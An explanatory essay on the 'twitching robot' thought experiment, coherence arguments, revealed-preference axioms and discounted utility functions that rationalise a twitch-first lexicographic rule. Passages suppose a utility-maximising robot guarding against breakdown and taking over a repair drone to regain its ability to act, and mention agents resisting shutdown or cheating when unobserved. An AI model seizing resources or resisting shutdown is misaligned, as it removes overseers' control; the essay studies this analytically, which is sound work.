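# Lexicographic action-selection rules and whether a utility function can rationalise them

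## What is the twitching robot, and what was it meant to show?

A lexicographic action-selection rule picks an agent's action by its place in a fixed order, like that of words in a dictionary, without considering the action's consequences. The twitching robot twitches whenever it can and otherwise takes whichever available action comes first in the dictionary. To describe behaviour as the pursuit of a goal, decision theorists normally look for a utility function, a scoring of the things the agent might care about, that the behaviour maximises. Because the robot chooses by alphabetical order, it seems to pursue no goal, so it is a good case for asking how much we learn about an agent when a utility function fits its behaviour.

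The twitching robot comes from *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, a 2018 essay by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Shah argued that theorems about rational choice do not give grounds for expecting very intelligent machines to have goals, and a robot that constantly twitches was one of his counterexamples. Readers disputed the example in the comments, where the rule about dictionary order came up in a parenthesis.

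### The vocabulary

The twitching robot is a small hypothetical robot with three actions: twitch, beep and repair its own wiring. Its only sensor is a lamp that usually shows green when the wiring is sound and red when it is damaged.

| Term | Meaning | Example from the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Menu | The set of actions available at a given moment | Twitch, beep and repair; only beep and repair once someone has cut the wire to the motor |
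| History | The full sequence of observations and actions so far | Green, twitch, green, beep, red |
| Policy | A rule that gives the agent's next action for every history | "Repair if the lamp is red now, otherwise beep" |
| Utility function | An assignment of numbers to whatever an observer takes the agent to care about | 1 for each twitch, 0 for each beep or repair |
| Expected utility | The average of the possible utilities, each weighted by its probability | A repair worth 10 if it works and 0 if it fails, with a success rate of 80%, has expected utility 8 |

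A policy has to cover every history, including those the robot will never encounter, so it contains much more than a record of what the robot has done.

Researchers often combine these pieces in a model called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each step the world is in some state that the agent cannot see directly. The agent receives imperfect evidence about the state, called an observation, and picks an action. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. For the robot, the hidden state is the condition of the wiring, the observation comes from the lamp, which is right nine times in ten, and a repair fixes damaged wiring with probability 0.8. In the standard version of the model, the agent has the same actions available at every step. A robot with a cut wire can still "twitch" in the sense that it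 can send the signal, although nothing moves.

### Strict and weak rationalisation

To rationalise a policy is to find a utility function that the policy maximises. Write V(π) for the expected utility of following a policy π. A utility function rationalises π weakly if V(π) ≥ V(π′) for every alternative π′, so that π is among the best policies but may share the top place. It rationalises π strictly if V(π) > V(π′) for every π′ that leads to different behaviour. (Two policies that disagree only about histories that never arise lead to the same behaviour and have to tie.)

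Every policy can be weakly rationalised. If a utility function assigns 7 to every possible outcome, then every policy has an expected utility of 7 and so maximises expected utility, whether the robot always twitches, always repairs or does nothing. An observer therefore learns nothing about a policy from finding that some utility function weakly rationalises it.

The strict version is worth asking about because it can fail. Suppose each twitch scores 1 and everything else scores 0, and the robot runs for five steps with a full menu. Constant twitching scores 5, while a robot that beeps once scores at most 4. This scoring therefore strictly rationalises constant twitching, but it does not rationalise constant beeping, even weakly.

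### Coherence arguments and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

A coherence argument is an attempt to show that an agent must maximise expected utility or else follow a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation. The usual illustration is a circular preference. Suppose an agent will pay a cent to swap a battery for a bulb, another cent to swap the bulb for a cable, and a third to swap the cable for the battery. After three trades it has the battery it began with and is three cents poorer. An agent that refused all three trades would still have the battery and the three cents.

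John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem in this area in the 1940s. It concerns an agent that chooses between lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. They put four conditions on the agent's preferences:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
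- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery, in the same proportion, into two others does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

If all four hold, we can assign each outcome a number so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. The assignment is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit. The theorem leaves open what counts as an outcome. Outcomes may be sums of money, states of the world at a moment, or entire histories, and most of what follows depends on this freedom.

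### Shah's argument

Shah was answering an argument that starts from these results and concludes that a sufficiently intelligent machine is dangerous whatever else is true of it. On this argument, humans could not expect to spot a failure of coherence in an agent far more intelligent than they are, because the agent would already have spotted and corrected it, unless the correction was not worth the trouble. The agent will therefore look to humans like a maximiser of expected utility, and many people hold that such maximisers are dangerous.

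He granted that the agent will look like a maximiser and denied that anything alarming follows, because every policy looks like one. Given any policy at all, define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy collects 1 at every step, so it collects 10 over a run of ten steps, while a run that departs from it even once collects at most 9. Unlike the constant function, which every policy maximises equally, this function is maximised only by the chosen policy, so it meets the strict standard. Shah pointed to an earlier paper that contains the idea. In a reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), Ronny Fernandez observed that every object in the universe perfectly maximises the function that gives 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to any others.

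Shah reconciles this with the theorem having content by arguing that three of its four conditions barely apply here. An observer who knows the policy and watches a deterministic world sees one history and no lotteries. The fourth condition, transitivity, is trivially satisfied by ranking the history that happened above those that did not. The theorem is advice for an agent that already has probabilistic beliefs and a consistent ranking of outcomes. It gives no reason to think that a given agent has such a ranking, at least in the ordinary sense in which a person prefers tea to coffee.

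Shah then gave three agents that most readers would hesitate to credit with a goal:

- a robot that constantly twitches;
- an agent that always chooses the action that starts with the letter "A";
- an agent that follows a policy in which the action for every history was generated at random.

For the last of these agents, someone rolls dice beforehand, once for every possible history, and the agent looks up the result in a table. (The three-action robot with its two-colour lamp has two possible histories before its first action and twelve before its second, so the table grows quickly.) The function U fits each of the three agents exactly. No one can exploit them as the trader exploited the battery's owner, because it is hard to name anything the agents would count as a loss.

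Shah concluded from this that if every policy maximises some utility function, and some policies are not goal-directed, then maximising a utility function does not show that an agent is goal-directed. The standard reasons for fearing a maximiser need the stronger premise that the agent is goal-directed. Shah gave the example of Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources as a means to their other goals. He noted that Omohundro begins by defining an artificial intelligence as a system with goals.

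The argument's weak point is the term "goal-directed", which Shah acknowledged leaving to intuition. A critic could insist that the twitching robot has a goal, namely to twitch. But AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) notes that the argument doesn't need a full definition, because its conclusion holds on any definition of goal-directed behaviour that excludes some behaviour. If a critic widens the term to cover all behaviour, the inference to goal-directedness holds but no longer implies danger, because even a machine with random numbers for a policy would count as having goals.

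Shah saw no reason why the three agents could not be intelligent, though a critic might object that they are not and that only intelligent agents matter. A twitching robot might have an excellent model of the world and know how to bring about many results, without that knowledge being connected to its motor. Refusing to call it intelligent for that reason makes having goals part of the definition of intelligence. He agreed that nobody would set out to build such a robot, but that is a fact about the people who build machines, and he was disputing the claim that intelligence alone is enough to produce goal-driven behaviour. He made an exception for an agent that maximises a utility function explicitly represented inside it. Such a function has to be fairly simple to fit inside the agent, and he expected simple functions to produce goal-driven behaviour most of the time.

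Shah showed that coherence does not logically entail goal-directed behavior, and it is hard to see a way round his argument. It doesn't settle how likely coherent agents are to be goal-directed. Katja Grace accepted the observation about twitching creatures but still argued for a pressure towards goals in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021).

### How the comments arrived at the rule

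One reader doubted that the twitching robot was harmless. If it tries to maximise the probability that it will go on twitching, it has a reason to guard against breakdown, and perhaps to gain control of resources for that purpose. The reader also asked how the robot's utility adds up over time, and whether it gets one unit per twitch with no discount for later ones.

Shah replied that he had not defined the robot by a utility function. He had in mind something like a random number generator connected to motor controls, an image he borrowed from another commenter. No part of such a device calculates utilities. He agreed that a superintelligent agent trying to maximise its own twitching would be a threat. But if the random-number robot breaks down, breaking down is just what it does next, and the utility function that fits its behaviour assigns 1 to breaking at that exact moment.

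The two of them were describing different robots, one that has twitching as its goal and one that twitches without having that goal. An observer cannot tell the robots apart as long as nothing interferes with the motor.

The thread also contains an explicit utility function for constant twitching, which Shah credited to Jessica Taylor. It rewards every twitch but discounts later ones so steeply that a twitch now is worth more than all future twitches combined. An agent with this utility function therefore never gives up a twitch now to secure later ones.

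The objector then supposed that the breakdown happens now and prevents the robot from twitching for a good while. Since only later twitches can then make a difference, the agent will do whatever gets it twitching again soonest, which might include taking over a repair drone. The steep discount therefore protects against scheming only while the robot is able to twitch.

The commenter replied that an agent in a POMDP can always take any of its actions. The objector countered that a POMDP is an abstraction, while real agents can suffer interference and the connection to a motor can break. The commenter answered that saying an AI "has a utility function" already presupposes some abstraction of what an agent is. In all the abstractions the commenter knew of, the agent can take one of a specified set of actions at each step, and a designer can easily include twitching in that set.

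The commenter then conceded in brackets that there are trivial ways to restrict the set of actions, but said a utility function could still rationalise the policy "twitch if you can, take the lexicographically first action you can otherwise". Nobody wrote out that utility function, and the discussion moved on to a broader claim about any "reasonable" process that turns goals into actions.

Stated exactly, for a menu M the twitch-first rule is:

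- if twitch is in M, twitch;
- if it is not, take the member of M that comes first in dictionary order.

This rule is a policy only if the history determines the menu of available actions, and the simplest way to ensure that is to include the menu in the robot's observations. The rule combines two of Shah's examples. It keeps the twitching robot's one habit and adds a fallback similar to that of the agent that chooses actions starting with "A". Dictionary order is an improvement because it always selects one action, whereas a menu may contain no action that starts with "A", or several.

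When all three actions are available, the robot twitches. If the wire is cut, only beep and repair remain, and the robot beeps. It keeps beeping at every later step, although a successful repair would let it twitch again. If the builders had labelled the repair action "adjust", the robot would have repaired itself, but only because "adjust" comes before "beep" alphabetically. The robot that the objector had in mind would have started the repair at once. A utility function that strictly rationalises the rule must therefore make beeping better than repairing, even when only a repair could let the robot twitch again.

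## Is taking the first available action on a list a rational way to choose?

Economists call a pattern of choice rational if some ranking of the options explains it, meaning that the chooser always takes the highest-ranked option on the menu. The twitch-first rule is rational in this sense, because the robot in effect ranks twitch first and every other action below it in dictionary order, then takes the highest-ranked action available.

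A ranking can pass the test without being sensible. Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, describes someone with a great fear of odd numbers who prefers $2 to $1,001 and $1,001 to $1. Offered $1 or $1,001, this person takes $1,001, but takes $2 if that is also offered. Border calls these choices rational in the technical sense but expects most sane people to call them irrational.

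To apply the test exactly, suppose that the robot chooses only once, with no later steps to consider. A choice function is a rule that picks an action from every possible menu. (Border's definition lets it pick several actions at once, to allow for ties, but the twitch-first rule never produces a tie.) Three actions make seven menus:

| Menu | Robot's choice | Utilities of the actions on the menu |
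|---|---|---|
| Twitch, beep, repair | Twitch | 2, 1, 0 |
| Twitch, beep | Twitch | 2, 1 |
| Twitch, repair | Twitch | 2, 0 |
| Beep, repair | Beep | 1, 0 |
| Twitch | Twitch | 2 |
| Beep | Beep | 1 |
| Repair | Repair | 0 |

The right-hand column gives twitching a utility of 2, beeping 1 and repairing 0. In every row, the robot's choice has a higher utility than any other available action, so these utilities strictly rationalise the rule. For a list of n actions, the same method gives a utility of n − r to the action in place r. Any other decreasing numbers, such as 100, 3 and −5, would also work. The gaps between utilities matter in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem because the agent compares lotteries. Here the robot gets whichever action it picks, so only the order matters.

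### Two conditions for consistent choice

We can also test a choice function without first guessing a ranking. Amartya Sen's property α, or contraction consistency, requires that an agent who chooses x from a menu still choose x when some of the other options are removed. In symbols, if A ⊆ B, x ∈ A and c(B) = x, then c(A) = x, where c(M) is the agent's choice from menu M.

The weak axiom of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson introduced to study consumers' purchases, applies to any two menus, whether or not one contains the other. For an agent that always picks a single option, the axiom means that if the agent chooses x when y is available, it never chooses y when x is available.

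The twitch-first rule satisfies both conditions. If the robot chooses x from B, then x comes before everything else in B on the robot's list. Removing other actions doesn't change that, so α holds. The weak axiom also holds, because the robot could choose x over y from one menu and y over x from another only if x came both before and after y on the list.

For an agent that picks exactly one option from every menu, α alone guarantees that a ranking exists, a result that *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) credits to a 1971 paper by Sen. When there are finitely many actions, we can construct the ranking by offering the agent all of them and writing its choice at the top of a list. We then remove that action, offer the rest, write the new choice second, and continue until no actions remain. For any menu A, let x be the member of A that is highest on the list. Every member of A was still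 on offer when the agent chose x, so by α the agent also chooses x from A, which makes the list the required ranking.

The matching result for the weak axiom goes back to Kenneth Arrow in 1959 and to Sen. Schenone (2023) states that choices satisfy the axiom if and only if a complete and transitive ranking explains them. This holds only if we know the agent's choices from enough menus, and Border notes that all menus of up to three options are enough. Suppose a different robot chooses twitch over beep, beep over repair and repair over twitch, and never faces all three together. It satisfies the weak axiom because it never reverses a choice between the same two actions, but its choices form a cycle, so no transitive ranking fits them.

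Marcel Richter's congruence axiom covers such cases because it applies to chains of choices. If the agent has chosen x over y and y over z, it may not take z and reject x when both are available, and the same goes for longer chains. The circular robot violates this axiom because it chooses twitch over beep and beep over repair, but repair over twitch. The twitch-first robot satisfies it because it only chooses actions over ones lower on its list, so no chain of its choices can return to its starting point.

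### Most ways of choosing fail the test

Suppose a robot takes the second action on the list, or the only action if there is just one. From twitch, beep and repair it chooses beep. If twitch is removed, repair becomes the second action and the robot chooses that, although beep is still available. This violates α. No utility function u over the three actions can reproduce this behaviour, since the first choice requires u(beep) > u(repair) and the second requires u(repair) > u(beep). Counting "beep when twitch is available" and "beep when it is not" as different options would remove the inconsistency, but the same method would make any choices look consistent.

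Counting choice functions shows how demanding the test is. With three actions, there are two possible choices from each of the three pairs and three from the full menu, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 choice functions. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 strict rankings, and each produces a different choice function because any two rankings disagree about at least one pair. So 6 of the 24 choice functions pass the test.

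The other 18 fail for one of two reasons. The choices from pairs form a cycle in 2 of the 8 possible patterns, and each of these can be combined with any of the three choices from the full menu, which gives 6 failures. In the other 6 patterns, the choices from pairs fit a ranking, but the agent may take either of the two lower-ranked actions from the full menu, which gives 12 more. The second-action rule is one of these 12. It chooses from pairs as though repair were the best action and twitch the worst, but takes beep when all three are available.

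With four actions there are six pairs, four menus of three and one menu of four, so there are 2⁶ × 3⁴ × 4 = 20,736 choice functions. Only 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 of them, or one in 864, come from a strict ranking. Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson (2022), in *Bounded rationality is rare*, calculate that the share falls to about 4 in 10 billion with five actions, and they prove that it tends to zero as the number of actions grows. If someone fixed an agent's choice from each menu at random, the choices would almost certainly not fit any strict ranking.

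This is consistent with Shah's point that every policy maximises some utility function. His function can score the same action differently after different histories, so if the history includes the menu, the score can change with the menu. Such a function can therefore fit any rule, including the second-action rule. The utilities 2, 1 and 0 are more restricted, because beeping has to be worth 1 whatever else the robot could do. Nearly all randomly generated rules fail to meet this restriction, so we learn something about the twitch-first rule from the fact that it does.

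The counts assume that we know the agent's choice from every menu, which Giarlotta and colleagues acknowledge hardly happens in practice. Someone who has watched the robot only while its wiring was sound has seen it choose from only one menu, where it chose to twitch. Eight of the 24 choice functions are consistent with that observation, and only two of those eight come from a ranking. This isn't a problem for the twitch-first rule itself, because the rule specifies what the robot would do with each menu.

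### Choosing by checklist

The twitch-first rule belongs to a family of checklist procedures that psychologists and marketing researchers have used to describe how people choose. A checklist is a fixed sequence of properties. The chooser discards every option that lacks the first property, unless all the options lack it, and then does the same with the next property. The three-action robot's checklist is "is a twitch" followed by "is a beep".

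Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *A million answers to twenty questions*, show that choosing by applying criteria in a fixed order is "nearly equivalent" to maximising utility. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd had stressed the contrast between the two. A 2008 discussion paper by Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti, with the same title, gives the example of a car buyer who sets a maximum price, then asks for a manual transmission, then a sports car, then an Italian one. The buyer chooses as if maximising a utility function without ever consulting one.

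Their proof starts by giving each option a row of 1s and 0s, with a 1 in place i if the option has property i. Of two options, the one with a 1 at the first place where their rows differ ranks higher. A checklist can never eliminate the top-ranked option on a menu. It could do so only at a property that the top option lacks and a surviving rival has. Since both options survived every earlier property, their rows would first differ there, and the rival would rank higher.

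Mandler and colleagues turn the ranking into a utility function by adding 1/3ⁱ for each property i that an option has. Twitching then scores 1/3, beeping 1/9 and repairing 0. Powers of a third shrink so fast that each property outweighs all later ones together. The first adds 1/3, for example, while 1/9 + 1/27 + 1/81 and so on add up to only 1/6. With powers of a half, an option with only the first property could tie with one that had all the others on an endless checklist, because 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 and so on add up to 1/2.

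Conversely, if every menu is finite, anyone who maximises a utility function could make the same choices with a checklist that finishes eliminating options in finitely many steps. On an infinite menu, a checklist may keep eliminating options for ever without isolating the best one.

A checklist can be far shorter than the list of actions it sorts. Suppose a robot has eight actions in a fixed order and checks three properties in turn: whether an action is in the first four places, whether it is in place 1, 2, 5 or 6, and whether it is in an odd-numbered place. If only the sixth, seventh and eighth actions are available, the first property eliminates nothing and the second leaves only the sixth, which is the first available action on the list. In general, k properties can sort 2ᵏ actions, so 20 are enough for a million.

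The properties must stay the same from menu to menu. Mandler and colleagues contrast their model with a shopper who looks first for cameras on the top shelf. If two shops stock the same cameras on different shelves, the shopper may buy a different camera in each. The second-action rule has the same defect, because whether beep comes second depends on what else is available, and no checklist can find the second action. Which action comes first also depends on the menu, but the robot can find it by checking for twitch, then for beep, and so on, always in the same order.

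The equivalence concerns the choices alone. In this theory, calling the rule rational means only that the robot's choices from different menus fit together.

### When the list has no first action

Any finite menu has a first action in dictionary order, but an infinite one may not. Suppose twitch is unavailable and the menu consists of b, ab, aab, aaab and so on, each name having one more a at the front. In dictionary order, ab comes before b, aab before ab, and aaab before aab. Every action has another before it, so the rule selects nothing.

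A utility function can represent the robot's preferences, although some lexicographic preferences over several attributes have none. If the name with k a's has utility k/(k + 1), then b gets 0, ab gets 1/2, aab gets 2/3 and aaab gets 3/4, so names earlier in dictionary order always get higher utilities. But these utilities approach 1 without reaching it, so no name has the highest utility, and a utility maximiser would be as unable to choose as the robot.

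For the rule to select an action from every possible menu, the order must be a well-order, meaning that every non-empty collection of actions has a first member. Sorting names by length, and alphabetically within each length, gives a well-order, so b comes before ab, and ab before aab. Because a finite alphabet gives finitely many names of each length, each action has a finite position r in the order. Assigning each action a utility of 1/r reproduces the order, and giving twitching a utility of 2 instead keeps it on top. Numbering the actions 1, 2, 3 and so on as engineers add them works equally well.

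A well-order can put one infinite list after another. Suppose the robot prefers every odd-numbered action to every even-numbered one, and prefers lower numbers within each group. Any menu still has a first action, and a utility of 1 + 1/m for odd m and 1/m for even m reproduces the order.

A designer who wants to keep ordinary dictionary order can instead require every menu to be finite. A finite menu has a first action even if there are infinitely many possible names. Limiting names to ten letters also works, because a finite alphabet then yields only finitely many names. With continuous controls, a menu can still lack a first action. A motor that can turn through any angle greater than zero has no smallest turn, so a robot told to make the smallest available turn has nothing to choose. A digital controller with finitely many settings avoids this because one of them must be the smallest.

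## Which utility function makes an agent follow the rule over time?

When the robot chooses only once, utilities of 2 for twitching, 1 for beeping and 0 for repairing reproduce the twitch-first rule. They can fail when the robot chooses repeatedly and we add up the utilities, because an action can now change which actions are available next. Suppose someone has cut the wire to the motor and the robot has ten steps left. Beeping throughout gives a total of 10, while one repair followed by nine twitches gives 18. A robot that maximised this total would repair the wire, but the rule requires it to beep. A utility function for the rule therefore needs both utilities for the actions and weights that set how much each later step counts.

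### Counting twitches

Jessica Taylor's function was meant for a simpler policy, constant twitching. If we number the steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the total utility is

the sum over all t of (1/3)ᵗ × (1 if the robot twitches at step t, 0 otherwise).

A twitch now adds 1 to the total, a twitch one step later adds 1/3, and a twitch two steps later adds 1/9. The discount factor, γ, is the weight of each step relative to the one before, so here γ = 1/3.

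Twitching at every later step adds 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2. (In general, γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ) for any γ between 0 and 1.) A twitch now is therefore worth twice as much as all later twitches together. The same ratio holds at later steps. For example, a twitch at step 5 adds 1/243, and all the twitches after it add at most 1/486.

In a standard POMDP the steep discount is unnecessary. The robot can always send the signal to twitch, so constant twitching earns the highest possible score at every step, whatever γ is. With γ = 0.99, constant twitching scores a total of 100, and a robot that skips only the first twitch scores 99.

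The discount matters only if the robot can lose future twitches. Suppose someone is about to cut the wire permanently, and the robot can prevent this only by spending the present step on a beep that raises the alarm. Twitching now scores 1 but rules out all later twitches, while beeping scores 0 now and γ/(1 − γ) from later twitches. With γ = 0.99 the later twitches are worth 99, so a maximiser beeps. With γ = 1/3 they are worth 1/2, so it twitches. The two plans tie at γ = 1/2, and any discount factor below that would have served Taylor's purpose as well as 1/3.

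Taylor's function also works only if a twitch takes up the whole step. The objector in the comment thread pointed out that a robot able to twitch and do something else at the same time would be an immediate threat. Suppose the robot can either twitch silently or twitch while beeping the alarm. Both options score 1 now, but only the alarm saves the later twitches, so a maximiser sounds it however steep the discount. A steep discount only stops the robot from giving up present utility for future utility, and beeping while it twitches loses no present utility.

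### When the robot cannot twitch

The same thing happens once twitching is off the menu. With a cut wire, the robot can beep or repair, and Taylor's function gives both actions a score of 0. The future then decides between them. Suppose for simplicity that a repair takes one step and always works. If the robot repairs at once and then twitches for ever, it scores

0 + 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2.

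If it beeps for ever, it scores 0. Beeping once before the repair delays every twitch by a step and scores 1/6. The best plan is to repair immediately, whereas the twitch-first rule has the robot beep for ever. (An unreliable repair would score less than 1/2, but still more than 0.)

A steeper discount doesn't help. With γ = 1/1000, repairing and then twitching is worth 1/999, which is still more than 0. Taylor's function therefore produces the first half of the rule, "twitch if you can", but gets the second half wrong in any environment where some action restores the ability to twitch.

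This bears out the objector's worry about the repair drone. The objector thought the robot would need only limited power to get back to twitching, but a drone the agent had taken over could keep working for it while the original robot only twitched. Suppose the robot can get back to twitching after one step if it seizes the drone, but after three if it mends the wire by itself. Under Taylor's function the first plan scores 1/2 and the second 1/18, so a maximiser seizes the drone.

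### Scoring every action by its place on the list

A rank utility scores each action by its place on the robot's list and steeply discounts actions taken later, which makes beeping worth more than repairing. With n actions, the first on the list scores n − 1, the next n − 2, and so on down to 0 for the last. The three-action robot still gets 2 for a twitch, 1 for a beep and 0 for a repair, but now with a discount factor such as 1/4.

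The table compares plans for a robot with a cut wire, again assuming that a repair always works.

| Plan | Taylor's function, γ = 1/3 | Rank utility, γ = 1/4 | Rank utility, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beep for ever | 0 | 4/3 | 10 |
| Beep once, repair, then twitch for ever | 1/6 | 7/6 | 17.2 |
| Repair, then twitch for ever | 1/2 | 2/3 | 18 |

With γ = 1/4, beeping forever scores 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or 4/3. Repairing scores nothing now, and the later twitches score 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …), or 2/3. The rank utility therefore favours beeping, as the rule requires. This result depends on the steep discount. With γ = 0.9, later steps count for so much that repairing scores higher, as the last column shows.

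### How steep the discount has to be

We can prove that γ = 1/4 works in every environment, not just in one example, by comparing the rule with any other policy, starting from the first step at which the two choose different actions.

Until that step, the two policies have the same score. At that step, the rule takes the highest-ranked action on the menu. The other policy takes one at least one place lower, so it loses at least 1. Afterwards, the most that could go in its favour is that it scores n − 1 at every step while the rule scores 0 at every step. Measured from the step where they part, this later gain is at most (n − 1) × γ/(1 − γ). The rule is certain to come out ahead if

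(n − 1)γ/(1 − γ) < 1.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives (n − 1)γ < 1 − γ, and adding γ to both sides gives nγ < 1. Any discount factor below 1/n is therefore small enough. For three actions, γ must be below 1/3, so 1/4 works.

The proof doesn't depend on what the actions do, how the menus change or whether the robot can foresee either. If outcomes are random, the same limit applies to every possible future and so to their average. It also applies to runs that end early, because a run that has ended adds 0 at each later step, the same as the lowest-ranked action. So with γ below 1/n, the rank utility strictly rationalises the twitch-first rule in every environment with those n actions.

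If a single γ has to work in every environment, 1/n is the exact limit. Suppose the robot can twitch or beep, but twitching now would leave it only useless repairs for ever, while beeping now would let it twitch for ever afterwards. The rule selects twitching, which scores 2 in total. Beeping first scores 1 + 2γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 1/4 that is 5/3, so twitching scores higher. With γ = 1/3 it is exactly 2, a tie, and with γ = 0.4 it is 7/3, so beeping first scores higher. In some environments a larger γ may work. In the cut-wire example, beeping for ever is the best plan for any γ below 1/2.

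For a single choice, any decreasing scores work, including 100, 3 and −5. Over time the gaps between scores also matter, because the robot can accept a small loss now for a large gain later. The smallest gap here is 8 and the whole range is 105, so we need 105γ/(1 − γ) < 8, and the discount factor γ must be below 8/113, or about 0.07. Evenly spaced scores, such as 2, 1 and 0, allow the largest discount factor because they make the smallest gap as large as possible for a given range.

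The discount becomes more extreme as the list of actions grows. With a thousand actions, γ must be below 1/1000, so a score at the next step counts for less than a thousandth of the same score now. With infinitely many actions, no set of scores works. If the scores are bounded, some gaps between them are arbitrarily small, and no positive γ is small enough for all of them. If the scores are unbounded, a later gain can outweigh any given loss.

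A small positive γ keeps every step in the total while making the robot act as if only the present step mattered. Setting γ to 0 would avoid the calculation, and *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) notes that optimal policies then greedily maximise the reward of the next state. But the total would count only the first step, so all policies that begin with the same action would tie.

### Reading the total as a number

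We can write the total utility of a run as a single number whose digits are the robot's scores. In an ordinary decimal such as 2.21, each digit counts for a tenth as much as the one before it, so the number means 2 + 2/10 + 1/100. With γ = 1/4, each step counts for a quarter as much as the one before, so the scores are the digits of a number in base 4. Beeping for ever is 1.111… in base 4, and repairing followed by endless twitching is 0.222…

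The larger of two such numbers is the one with the larger digit at the first place where they differ, just as the alphabetical order of two words depends on the first letter where they differ. A robot that maximises the total therefore makes its first score as high as possible, then its second, and so on, which means taking the highest-ranked action on each menu. Checklists work the same way, with a list of properties instead of a sequence of steps.

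Comparing numbers digit by digit fails in one case, when one of the numbers ends in an endless run of the highest digit. In decimals, for example, 0.999… and 1 are the same number although their first digits differ. Similarly, 0.222… = 1 in base 3, which explains the tie at γ = 1/3, where a score of 1 now was worth exactly as much as a score of 2 at every later step. In base 4, the highest digit is 3, and none of the three-action robot's actions scores 3, so this kind of tie cannot arise.

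A robot with up to nine actions can use γ = 1/10, and each digit of its total is then the score for one step. If the three-action robot twitches twice, loses its wire and beeps twice before the run ends, its total is 2.211. When 1/γ is not a whole number, the scores are no longer digits in the usual sense, but the first step where two runs' scores differ still determines which total is larger, as long as γ is below 1/n.

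### Rewarding whatever the policy prescribes

A rank utility works only for a rule that takes the highest available action on a fixed list. Shah's function U(h, a), which gives 1 for the prescribed action and 0 for any other, also works for rules without a fixed list. Shah pointed out that Taylor's function applies only to an agent that takes the same action across all histories.

For the twitch-first robot, whose history includes the present menu, Shah's function gives 1 for any twitch, 1 for a beep when twitch is unavailable, and 1 for a repair when nothing else is available. A robot with a cut wire and ten steps left then scores 10 by beeping throughout, but 9 if it repairs the wire and twitches for the other nine steps.

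The two functions discourage the repair for different reasons. Under the rank utility, a twitch is worth more than a beep, so the repair would bring a gain later, and only the steep discount makes that gain too small to matter. Under Shah's function, a prescribed beep is worth as much as a prescribed twitch, so the robot gains nothing from a working wire. The discount can therefore be mild, or absent if the run has a fixed length.

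An endless run needs a discount. Without one, a robot that always follows the rule and a robot that breaks it once both have an infinite total, so we cannot rank them. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the first robot scores 1/(1 − γ) and the second scores γᵗ less, where t is the step at which it broke the rule, counting from 0. If γ = 0.9, the first robot scores 10, and a robot that breaks the rule only at the second step (t = 1) scores 9.1.

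For this idea, Shah pointed to an earlier paper, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). In it, Leike, Krueger and colleagues propose that a machine learn what its user wants from the user's feedback. The machine would turn the feedback into a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to the agent's conduct, and a second process would train the agent to maximise that reward. They hoped this would address a class of problems, such as agents that resist being switched off or cheat when nobody is watching.

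This hope makes sense only if a suitable reward function exists, and Leike and colleagues give a short proof that one does. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves well and avoids all those problems. They argue that if H is not empty, we can reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far is in H, and any policy that maximises this reward will stay in H. They warn that the proof does not settle practical questions, such as whether a reward model could represent the function or learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

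The proof also applies to pointless behaviour. Let H be the set of histories in which the robot has obeyed the twitch-first rule at every step. A reward for staying in H makes obedience the best policy. The proof requires that some policy can keep the history inside the chosen set whatever the environment does. H meets this condition because it restricts only the robot's actions. A set that required the lamp to stay green might not meet it, since the robot does not fully control the lamp.

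The choice of H also determines whether the rationalisation is strict. If H contains all the histories in which an agent behaves well, many policies may remain inside it, and they all tie. If H contains only the histories that a single deterministic policy can produce, only that policy's behaviour earns the full reward.

### Runs that can end

David Krueger, a co-author of the paper, partly agreed with Shah's argument but noted that the paper's construction rewards the agent for having a history that belongs to H, whereas Shah's function rewards it for doing what the policy prescribes at the present step, whatever it did before. Under Shah's function, a robot that breaks the rule can therefore earn 1 again at the next step. Krueger thought an agent might exploit this by departing from the policy to collect more utility later, for example by avoiding a terminal state, where the run ends.

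Suppose the robot's motor has overheated. If the robot twitches now, the motor will burn out and the run will end. If it does anything else for one step, the motor will cool down and allow ten safe twitches before the run ends. The twitch-first rule has the robot twitch now, which scores 1 under Shah's function without a discount. Beeping now scores 0, but the ten twitches that follow score 10 in total because the rule prescribes each of them. The robot therefore maximises this function by breaking the rule now.

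Krueger fixes this by giving the agent 0 at every step after its first departure from the policy. If the robot beeps, it scores 0 for the beep and 0 for each of its ten later twitches, so twitching at once is better, with a score of 1. The same holds in every environment, because any other policy scores the same as the prescribed one until it first departs and 0 from then on, while the prescribed policy scores at least 1 more.

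A steep discount also solves the problem, as the table shows for the robot with the overheated motor.

| Utility function | Twitch at once, ending the run | Beep, then twitch ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Shah's function, no discount | 1 | 10 |
| Shah's function with Krueger's remedy, no discount | 1 | 0 |
| Shah's function, γ = 1/3 | 1 | About 0.5 |
| Rank utility, γ = 1/4 | 2 | About 1.67 |

For Shah's function, any γ below 1/2 is small enough, however many actions the robot has. The function uses only the scores 0 and 1, so a departure from the policy loses 1 point now and can gain at most γ/(1 − γ) later. Shah's scores with Taylor's discount factor of 1/3 therefore strictly rationalise any deterministic policy in any environment, including one where runs can end.

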